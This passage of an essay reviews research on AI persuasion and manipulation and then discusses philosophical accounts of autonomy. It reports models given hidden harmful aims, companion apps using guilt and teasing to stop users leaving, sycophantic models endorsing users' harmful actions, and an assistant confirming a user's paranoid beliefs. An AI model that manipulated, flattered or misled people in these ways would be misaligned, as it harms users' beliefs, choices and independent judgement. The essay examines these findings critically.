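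The health results were different, possibly because the cards in that task looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may result from its safety training. Indian participants differed from the Americans and the British in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health they were more willing to act, although fewer of them became firmer in their existing views. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign and spend, and may be weak evidence of who is easier for an AI to manipulate.

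In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 American and British adults pick a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person dependent on AI or promoting risky investments, and in others it had a benevolent hidden aim or none. People whose assistant had a harmful aim were twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief.

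Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. That average ignores direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden aim. Some movement is also likely anyway, since few people would put a slider in the same place twice. The median change was close to zero when direction was counted. The doubled odds are better evidence because they compare movement towards a particular belief.

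Shen and colleagues also found that most automated tests for manipulative language failed to predict how much people's beliefs changed. Neither they nor the DeepMind researchers followed up with participants, so nobody knows whether the loneliest participants still believed the next day that AI could give them emotional support.

### Political persuasion by weight of facts

The largest experiments have studied political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved about 9 points on a 100-point scale towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

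Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's weaknesses. In this study, giving the model personal information increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. That is reassuring, but the information included only the person's opinion, the reasons for it and up to nine facts such as age and party. The businesswoman's assistant has read years of her letters, and we can infer little from this result about what it could do with them.

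The most successful strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. But only 81% of the claims across all the conversations were accurate, and the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of producing so many claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

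An AI that persuades people is less worrying if any competent person could do the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore compared several models with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. Everyone argued by text, and the researchers compared the results with those of a chat on a neutral subject.

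| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones.

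This kind of persuasion is hard to classify under philosophical accounts of manipulation. Like rational persuasion, it gives its reasons openly, but rational persuasion is also supposed to let the target assess those reasons, and nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. If the claims are true, the conversation resembles a good but hurried lecture. If nobody involved cares whether they are true, it fits Michael Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness about reasons.

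Accurate information can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by 16.5 points more than it did among people who chatted about something else, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and found almost all of them true. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could not change such believers' minds, so it counts in AI's favour that these conversations did so by relying on people's ability to follow an argument.

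In January 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that a model arguing for a conspiracy theory could raise belief about as much as a model arguing against one could lower it. But when they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Requiring accuracy therefore gives some protection, but whoever writes the model's instructions decides whether to require it.

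### From opinions to actions

An operator who wants money or votes needs people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people who had a persuasive conversation with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had a neutral one. The petitions covered issues such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. The effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated, so a large effect on what people say they think is a poor guide to what they will do. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue increased its effect on attitudes but not on signing.

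The AI had a similar advantage in persuading people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by about 7p per person compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased them by 21p, although people part more easily with a £1 windfall than with their own savings.

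Signing and giving are both choices, so these results are closer to what critics would have to show. But the AI persuaded people to donate by telling them what a donation would achieve, which most people would call fundraising rather than manipulation. The results show how much power an operator could have, and the DeepMind experiment shows that people also respond when the operator's aim is secret. They don't show that a company could get people to make a major sacrifice that they would hate on reflection, and ethics committees would rightly block any experiment that tried to test this.

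### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the experiment with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no more generous than other participants.

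The two-point effect that remained after a fifteen-minute conversation is small, which should reassure anyone who fears that one conversation could transform a person. There is less reassurance for people who consult an assistant every day, because nobody has tested what remains after three hundred such conversations on the same theme. The effects might add up, or people might tire of the subject after the fifth conversation.

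Experiments on social media feeds come closer to testing repeated influence, but their results conflict. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds. After three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. This is evidence against the idea that feeds quickly change their users, but it doesn't rule out that the feeds had influenced them before the experiment began.

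A later experiment suggests how that could happen. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held somewhat more conservative views on several current issues, while those who had switched away from it had hardly changed. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The algorithm had changed what its users would see later, much as Stuart Russell predicts. But it did not change which party they supported, so the study is evidence that the algorithm changed opinions and habits, but only weak evidence that it changed values.

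### Companions that make it hard to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for a while and then said they were leaving. The companion responded with one of six manipulative tactics about two times in five. These included implying that the user was hurting it by going, asking questions that demanded an answer, and hinting at a secret it had been about to share. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none of the six tactics, so companion apps can avoid them.

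The researchers then tried the tactics on American adults. In the most effective case, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as they did when the companion let them go. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Many recognised the manipulation and said it made them more likely to give up the app.

This is the clearest evidence that commercial AI products manipulate people's choices. The effect is small, a few more minutes of chat, and the tactics don't seem to have changed people's preferences, since they still wanted to leave. A company might drop such tactics to avoid losing customers, but it would keep them if it measured only short-term message counts.

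It is harder to establish whether companions make people dependent. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether it used voice or text, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

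### Flattery

Flattery is easier to test because researchers can decide who receives it. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, participants who received flattering answers were more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

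If the businesswoman asked such an assistant about her sister, she might put off an apology she would otherwise have made. The experiment bears on her ability to judge for herself, because an adviser who always agrees removes one of the ordinary ways people find out they are wrong. However, the experiment measured what people intended to do straight afterwards, not whether anyone stopped speaking to a relative.

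### Conversations outside the laboratory

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

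Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

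In a typical bad case, the assistant confirmed something the user already suspected. A user who suspected that relatives or the police were spying on her asked if she was right, and the assistant emphatically said yes. She returned with a larger theory, and it agreed again. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a lover or a former partner and sent them unchanged. Some regretted it at once, writing "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

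In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They found no case in which someone's value judgements had demonstrably changed, but this offers little reassurance. They could see only one conversation at a time, so they could detect such a change only if the user mentioned it there, and a user content with their new values would have no reason to mention it.

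The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these users would have fared better with a friend, a horoscope or an internet forum. Most of them were not manipulated in the usual sense, because they asked for the verdicts and scripts. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received more approval than average, and such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. The higher approval is consistent with the experiments on flattery, and it is a bad sign for any company that trains its models on user approval.

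### Skills that weaken with disuse

People could also lose the ability to judge for themselves because they stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

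A fall of that size would matter to patients. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors or the patients, and the centres carried out more examinations after the AI was introduced, so tired doctors or healthier patients might explain part of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but become less vigilant, which would be easier to correct.

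An experiment in Turkish schools avoids some of these doubts. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics. These pupils did better during practice, but in a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The pupils failed to learn a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had.

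Both studies concern skills with right answers, such as spotting a growth on a screen. Deciding whether to forgive a sister takes a quite different kind of judgement. It is reasonable to suspect that this kind would also weaken with disuse, but nobody has run a similar study on it.

### The long record of exaggerated persuasion

Sceptics can point out that people have been wrong about irresistible persuasion before. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that subliminal messages on a cinema screen had increased sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn. The story caused public alarm, but Vicary later admitted that he had hardly any data. Advertisers have overestimated their ordinary methods too. When eBay stopped paying for search advertisements shown to people who typed its name, almost all of those visitors still came. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments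 on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect of advertising and canvassing on how people voted in general elections was zero.

The experiments probably exaggerate AI's power to persuade. Researchers paid people to read long political arguments to the end, with no rival there to respond. Few people would choose to do this outside a survey, as Hackenburg's teams acknowledge in both studies. In real campaigns, opponents reply and people also hear from their friends. Getting a message in front of people can matter more than how persuasive it is once they read it.

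This is a strong reply to anyone who expects chatbots to decide the next election, but a weaker one to critics who worry about assistants. Advertisements interrupt people, whereas people go to an assistant for advice. The businesswoman is already paying attention to hers, and on many subjects she will hear no other side. Laboratory studies of unfamiliar chatbots could therefore overstate the danger from political campaigns and understate the danger from a trusted assistant.

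### Values over years

Experiments have shown that people who control an AI can use it to change other people's beliefs, and some of their small choices, within minutes. Studies of flattery, dependence and lost skill suggest that ordinary use may weaken people's judgement, but they are too short or too narrow to establish this. The most serious form of the critics' claim requires AI to change people's basic values, such as how much they care about loyalty or ambition, and no study has measured whether years of using an assistant does so.

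Such a study would be slow, but its design is easy to describe. Researchers could record people's values with a standard questionnaire, randomly give some of them an assistant with a known slant, and question them and their families every year for a decade. The study would need the families' answers because carers of patients with brain stimulators noticed personality changes that the patients missed. It would be hard to justify deliberately giving people a slanted assistant for ten years, though, and a study with ordinary assistants would need a comparison group willing to do without one. Such people are becoming scarce, and their values may be unusual to begin with.

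## Whether a changed preference is still one's own

Suppose such a study found that ten years with an assistant had changed what people valued. A transhumanist could accept the result and deny that it mattered, because other people have always shaped what everyone wants. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Upbringing, friends and culture shape everyone's wants without their consent.
2. Those wants are still people's own.
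3. So a want can be a person's own even if others shaped it without her consent.
4. Shaping by AI doesn't differ from upbringing in any way that affects whose want it is.
5. So the wants that an AI system shapes are people's own too.

Some philosophers reject the second premise. Incompatibilists think people don't govern themselves if causes outside their control fully explain what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on this view, mind control merely draws attention to a problem with every motive that has such causes. But this view gives critics no objection specific to AI, because a mother's influence would raise the same problem as a machine's. Critics of AI would do better to attack the fourth premise.

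### How an assistant differs from a mother

When the businesswoman subscribed to her assistant, she wanted to keep her firm small so she could be home when her daughter finished school. Over five years, the assistant praised her plans for growth slightly more warmly than her other plans and mentioned fewer of their drawbacks. She now wants branches in six cities, which would require the company's most expensive subscription. She is proud of her ambition, but her sister thinks she has become someone else.

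The new ambition serves the company, whereas parents bringing up a child usually want the child's life to go well. This is a good reason for suspicion, because a want instilled to serve someone else's goal is less likely to suit the person who has it. But it doesn't settle whose want it is. A farmer who needs an heir may bring up his son to love farming, and the son's love of farming is still his own.

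The assistant also tailors its influence to her. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, argues that this sort of influence differs in kind from speeches and propaganda, because people can identify and dispute a speech's author, aim and message, while AI systems continuously rearrange the surroundings in which people form their preferences. The contrast with speeches is fair, but it is much weaker with families. A mother can tailor her influence to her child because she knows the child better than any company does, and growing up in a house full of books shapes a child's preferences without presenting a message the child can dispute.

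Children also influence their parents. They argue about bedtime and sometimes win, and over twenty years they change what their parents care about. Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry* builds on this point, which comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Parents and teachers influence children mostly through language, so they owe the child reasons and must be open to a good counterargument, even when the child is an infant who can't yet reply. Someone who alters another person's brain with a drug owes them no reasons, and the only standard for the method is whether it works. Sparrow concludes that education can leave a person free where a drug would not, even if both produce the same changes in her brain.

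The assistant is an awkward case for Sparrow because it uses language too. If the businesswoman objects to its advice, it may politely agree with her and still go on influencing her in the same way. Her objection doesn't reach the people who chose the score that the company trains it to raise, and they wouldn't have to answer it if it did. This seems the most important of the differences, although a child who watches television can't argue with the broadcaster either.

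The speed of a change matters less than it may seem to in judging whether a preference is still one's own. People change quickly when they fall in love or have a baby, and hardly anyone would say that a father's devotion to his newborn daughter is not his own. A slow change may seem more trustworthy because the person has time to test the new values on bad days and hear what friends think of them, but it can also be worse because it is harder to notice.

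People are poor at noticing changes in their preferences. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in Sweden where researchers asked people to pick the face they found most attractive, then handed them a different one. Most of them missed the switch and explained a choice they had never made. A change spread over five years would presumably be even harder to notice. The influence of upbringing is also hard to notice, but teenagers meet friends with different parents, and most cultures expect them to rebel a little. The businesswoman could cancel her subscription far more easily than a child can leave home, but she doesn't want to.

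So most of the differences are matters of degree, and the fourth premise is shaky but not plainly false. The second premise also needs qualifying, because a childhood in a cult, unlike an ordinary upbringing, may not leave people with wants of their own. If some upbringings take away a person's ownership of her wants, comparing the assistant to upbringing can't show that the assistant is harmless. We need a test that can tell a good upbringing from a bad one, which we can then apply to machines.

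### Wanting to have the desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered such a test in a 1971 paper. People have first-order desires, such as the desire for a drink, and desires about those desires, such as the wish not to want the drink. A person has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. An unwilling addict wants his desire to stop to prevail, but his craving moves him to take the drug against his will. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it. An addict whom Frankfurt called a wanton has no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

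On the simplest version of this test, a desire is a person's own if she endorses being moved by it. The businesswoman's desire to expand passes, because she is glad to have it. It would have failed if the assistant had given her the urge to open branches but left her wishing to be rid of it. The test therefore detects manipulation only when it is clumsy, because skilful manipulation produces the endorsement along with the desire.

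Frankfurt hints at this difficulty in a passage of his paper that Pomona College reproduces in its notes. He writes that a person may feel a lack of freedom when he realises that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". In the businesswoman's case, the match was neither her own doing nor chance.

Requiring a still higher desire to back her approval of the ambition doesn't help, because that desire would need backing too, and a thorough manipulator could supply all of these desires. Some philosophers have tried to stop the regress by looking for an attitude that nobody could disown. The best candidate is the desire to govern oneself. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if that desire motivates everything people do, it also motivates what they do under manipulation, so its presence doesn't distinguish manipulated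 actions from self-governed ones.

Other philosophers look at what a person can do with her desires. Some ask whether her motives respond to a wide range of reasons, and others ask whether she can reason about them and change them in light of her other beliefs. Suppose the businesswoman sees that her daughter is miserable, or that the second branch is losing money. If she can reconsider her plans, she has kept something important, but if she turns every piece of bad news into another argument for expansion, she is more like a victim of indoctrination. This is a better test than endorsement because it is harder to fake, but it isn't decisive. A manipulator could leave her sensitive to reasons in general and still change how much weight she gives each one. And a person can be too jealous or stubborn to respond to reasons and still be the author of what he does, as Othello was when he killed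 Desdemona.

### Looking back at how the desire arose

John Christman, another American philosopher, based the test on how a desire developed rather than on the person's present attitude toward it. In his 1991 version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. She must also be minimally rational when she reflects on it, and nothing may be impairing her ability to reflect. Christman later changed the test slightly, asking whether she would feel alienated from the desire after thinking about how she came to have it.

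The revision deals with an obvious counterexample. A violinist may discover that her father made her practise only so that he could boast about her. She may be appalled by that history and still love the violin without reservation, and on the revised test that love is her own.

Nobody can reconstruct the history of most desires well enough to apply Christman's test. The businesswoman's ambition is unusual because the company has a record of nearly every conversation behind it. Suppose she reads through five years of these conversations, along with a memo showing that customers with several branches pay three times as much. She might feel sick and cancel the lease on the third branch, which would mean the ambition was never fully hers. Or she might accept how the company influenced her, and the ambition would then pass the test.

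The woman's shrug is hard to interpret. She may have weighed the evidence and decided that the ambition suits her, or the assistant may have taught her to trust it. Christman's requirement that nothing impair her reflection is meant to distinguish these cases. But to apply it, we must know which influences impair reflection and which only inform it, and that is very close to the question we started with.

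Asking her earlier self would avoid the circle, because the assistant had not yet influenced her when she first subscribed. But this could hold her to wishes she has simply outgrown, which is also a problem with judging a system by its user's first preferences.

A more modest approach is to look for evidence that the assistant didn't produce. Her sister remembers what she used to want, and her old letters record it. She could also spend three months without the assistant and see what happens to the ambition. In Mantione's study, a patient's passion for Johnny Cash vanished when his stimulator ran down. If her ambition faded in the same way, it would seem to have depended on the assistant. If it lasted, that would prove less, since habits can persist after their causes are gone.

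This view treats ownership as something people argue about and settle together. *Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson 2008) criticises both Frankfurt's kind of theory and Christman's for failing to explain how people claim autonomy and how they dispute and settle those claims. When the sister says "this isn't you", she is challenging the businesswoman to defend the ambition in terms they both recognise, rather than describing the structure of anyone's desires. If the businesswoman can do that, she has a much better claim to the ambition than if she can only repeat that she is happy.

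### Beth's new values

Alfred Mele designed a case to show that whether a value is one's own depends partly on how one came to have it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office. On reflection, she endorses her new values as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

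If autonomy depended only on a person's present psychological structure, Ann and Beth would be equally autonomous. Most readers feel that they aren't, and that the difference must lie in how each woman acquired her values. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many people take cases like Beth's to show that moral responsibility depends on a person's history. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her mental life.

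Frankfurt was not persuaded. He wrote in 2002 that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for what he did with it, because circumstances beyond our control form all of us. This applies the argument from upbringing to brainwashing. Few people will accept it in Beth's case on her first morning. But Frankfurt has a point that nobody controls their first values, so it is unclear where a history of control could begin.

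In Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" (1997), brain damage leaves a man unable to enjoy anything. Doctors replace the damaged part with an artificial one based on the brains of thousands of dead people, and he eventually gains the power to set how much he likes each thing. He has to choose his tastes without any tastes to guide him. If a want were someone's own only when it came from earlier wants that were also their own, neither this man nor a baby could ever have a want of their own.

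Beth is in a different position, because she already had values and the dean's team bypassed them. This difference suggests a better account of why a preference's history matters. People can't choose their first values, but later changes are more their own when they use the values they already have to decide what to accept. This also explains why the length of time matters so little. If Beth had come to love long hours over five years by trying them and finding that she liked the work, she would have had many chances to reject them in light of her old values. She would not have had those chances if the dean had spent five years working on her whenever she was too tired to think, so the change would have been no more her own than the overnight one.

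The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from the "global" kind that reprograms all or most of a person's mind, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. With an assistant, ordinary manipulation could add up to the global kind. No single suggestion affected the businesswoman more than a pushy friend might, but thousands in the same direction could leave her about as changed as Beth. Her old values had some influence on the change, because she read each suggestion and could have rejected it, but less than she thinks, because the assistant left out some of the costs that those values would have led her to object to. Her ambition is therefore probably only partly her own.

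The ambition may also become more her own over time. If she runs the six branches for ten years, learns what she gives up for them and still wants them, it would be odd to tell her that the ambition belongs to the company. This wouldn't excuse the company. A man lured to Canada by a recruiter's lies may come to love the country, and his love is real even though the recruiter wronged him. Critics don't need to insist that her ambition isn't hers, because manipulating her can be wrong even if it is.

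### Autonomy as a process

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that everyone depends on others. The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whom Cavalli quotes from a 1990 interview, dismissed the idea of a person outside all influence as "a philosophical fantasy". He saw autonomy as an ongoing process. Cavalli develops this into a scale from complete determination by outside forces to complete self-determination, and people move along it as their circumstances change.

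Castoriadis accepts the first three steps of the argument from upbringing but doesn't grant the transhumanist the rest. If autonomy is the continuing activity of questioning what one has received, we can judge an influence by whether it keeps that activity going. A mother who teaches her daughter to argue has influenced her enormously and made her more autonomous. An assistant that finishes the businesswoman's thoughts for her may make her less autonomous even if it changes few of her wants.

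This helps us judge her situation more than her ambition. We can know that she questions things less than she did five years ago without knowing whether she wants the six branches. Cavalli would rather ask what surroundings help people think than search for an inner self. But the businesswoman has to decide whether to sign the next lease, and for that she needs to know something about this particular desire.

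Some relational philosophers demand something more definite. They say people can govern themselves only if they respect themselves and trust their own judgement, and that others can destroy that respect and trust. An assistant fails this test if it leaves its user a little less sure of herself each week, even if none of her preferences change. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made people more certain that they were right, so a flattering assistant would pass a test that measured only self-trust. The test must therefore require self-trust that survives disagreement.

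### A life that someone else designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas argues that choosing a child's genes to enhance her is a worse way of shaping her than any upbringing. A child can argue with her parents' plans as she grows up, and as an adult she can look back and reject them, but she can't undo their choice of genes that way. Habermas fears that she could not see herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else had settled part of it in advance. He also fears that she could not fully see herself as her parents' equal, because she could never choose their genes.

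The usual reply is that people don't choose their unplanned genes either. If a woman who inherits a musical ear by chance can still be the author of her life, it is hard to see why a woman whose parents selected that trait couldn't be, especially if she can use the talent in many ways or ignore it.

Habermas can answer that a girl born with a musical ear by chance can take up football without disappointing anyone, while a girl whose parents paid for hers knows what they wanted from her and may spend her life complying or rebelling. That seems true of some families, but it describes a strained relationship with her parents and doesn't show that her love of music is theirs. Pushy parents can cause the same strain with lessons alone. How people with designed genes would feel about their lives is also partly a question for psychologists, and no such people existed when Habermas was writing.

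His argument applies only partly to the businesswoman, because nobody fixed her ambitions before she was born and she can revise them. But a girl with designed genes at least knows who designed her and roughly why, while the businesswoman doesn't know that she isn't the sole author of her ambitions.

### Choosing to become someone else

The changes discussed so far come from outside, but transhumanists mostly have in mind people who set out to change themselves. Sparrow, who opposes most schemes for improving people's characters with drugs, accepts that people who use such drugs on themselves may become more autonomous. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and Sparrow remarks that he could instead have got too drunk to reach the helm. At worst, people who do this tyrannise their later selves, which they have a right to do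 within limits.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul found a problem with even these choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that people can become vampires. Those who have done it say it is marvellous and that no human could understand what it is like. A human deciding whether to join them can't imagine the life well enough to value it, and if she goes ahead, she will judge it by a vampire's values. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. A person can't base the decision on how good the experience will be by her own values, because she doesn't yet know what it is like and her values will change.

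An implant that made its users glad to have it would be a stronger version of the vampire case. If it acted directly on satisfaction, the company's truthful claim that every customer was satisfied would be no evidence that the implant was good, since customers would be just as satisfied with a device that did nothing else. Noland Arbaugh's enthusiasm for his Neuralink implant is much better evidence, because he can point to the games he plays with it, and people without implants can understand why he wanted to play them. A cautious buyer would also want to hear from people whose implants had been switched off for a while.

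Paul suggests that people can rationally make choices that will change their preferences if they value finding out who they will become. Someone might have a child for that reason. The reason is less attractive when a company decides who the person will become and can change that decision after the operation. Consenting to one known change is a better way to keep a later preference one's own.

### Making people morally better

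Moral enhancement means using drugs or other biomedical methods to give people better motives, which would change what people regard as most their own. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defends a limited form of it. He imagines Smith, who has some bad motives and can take a pill that will leave him with better ones by weakening some emotion. The pill has no side effects, and nobody is forcing him to take it. Douglas argues that it is morally permissible for Smith to take the pill. His examples of emotions worth weakening are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression.

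The British bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, doubts that emotions can be separated so neatly. A racist's aversion, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about people, which education can correct. Harris thinks upbringing, education and the law have already reduced racism a great deal. He also warns that a drug that dulled strong aversions might dull the ones morality needs, such as the horror people feel towards someone who has tortured a person they love.

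In his reply to Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas distinguishes two kinds of intervention. One implants a powerful desire to give money to charity, which might restrict a person's true self. The other reduces the biases that distort her moral reasoning, or her temptation to act against what she sincerely believes. Removing these obstacles gives her existing values more influence over what she does, so the result is more plausibly her own.

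The distinction is useful, and it fits the case of a woman who takes something to calm her temper before she talks to her sister. But someone has to decide which feelings are obstacles. The company could describe the businesswoman's attachment to her small firm as a bias towards the status quo, and claim that the assistant had merely freed her from it. Douglas would have to answer that the businesswoman must decide this herself, before the treatment starts.

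### The God Machine

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argued in 2008 that science was making it possible for a few people to kill millions, and that safe, effective moral enhancement should therefore be compulsory. In 2012 they added a thought experiment called the God Machine, which they don't expect anyone to build. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without their noticing. It intervenes only to stop grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, not lesser ones such as cheating on taxes. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea.

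Harris had already objected to this kind of protection in his 2010 paper. He borrowed a line from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man able to stand, "though free to fall". He argued that if people can't choose evil, their good behaviour isn't a choice either, and so isn't virtue.

Persson and Savulescu reply with an idea from another of Frankfurt's papers. Suppose a woman thinks about her reasons and decides to do the right thing. A mechanism in her brain would have stopped her if she had been about to decide otherwise, but it never had to act. She decided for the same reasons anyone else would, so she deserves the same praise. Similarly, someone who stays in a room because she likes the company stays there freely, even if the door is locked.

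Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If a government secretly cancels a man's passport, he is no longer free to travel abroad, even if he never tries to. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they have to. If the machine replaced the pills with sugar, it would take that option away from them, even if they died without ever trying to use it.

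Both sides seem to be right, because they are talking about different things. Harris shows that the machine removes an option from everybody. Persson and Savulescu show that a person who never contemplates murder keeps her own reasons and values, so her preferences are as much her own as they were before. The man whose mind the machine alters has a much weaker claim to his new preference. His decision to go home doesn't come from anything he cares about, and the hatred behind his plan may be untouched. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that an intervention can stop people from acting on immoral motives without removing the motives. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that a mechanism of this kind isn't moral enhancement.

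The machine would also cast some doubt on everyone else's self-control. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* points out that people seemingly couldn't justify praising themselves or others for not committing terrible crimes. A woman whose surge of rage passed, for example, would never know whether she or the machine had controlled it.

Sparrow objects mainly to the machine's power. A machine that can rewrite a murderer's intentions could rewrite anyone's, so everyone under it is in the position of the happy slave. Persson and Savulescu think this is exaggerated, because laws also restrict people, yet citizens of decent states aren't slaves. They suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's rules. But they would permanently forbid some acts and permanently permit others, and if the assembly were about to change one of these rules, the machine would change the members'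 minds. Citizens therefore couldn't get these rules repealed by campaigning, as they can with laws.

Harris also questions whether such a machine would keep to its instructions. It would have to judge for itself what counts as a grave wrong, and its reasoning might lead it to a monstrous rule. For example, it could conclude that beautiful sights lead people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be blind, and those children would not know what they had missed.

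Persson and Savulescu can still say that the victims of murder and torture matter more than the freedom to commit such crimes, and many people would agree. But that defence depends on how terrible the crimes are, because they accept that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. The assistant that gave the businesswoman her ambition was selling a more expensive subscription and wasn't preventing anything worse, so the defence doesn't apply to it.

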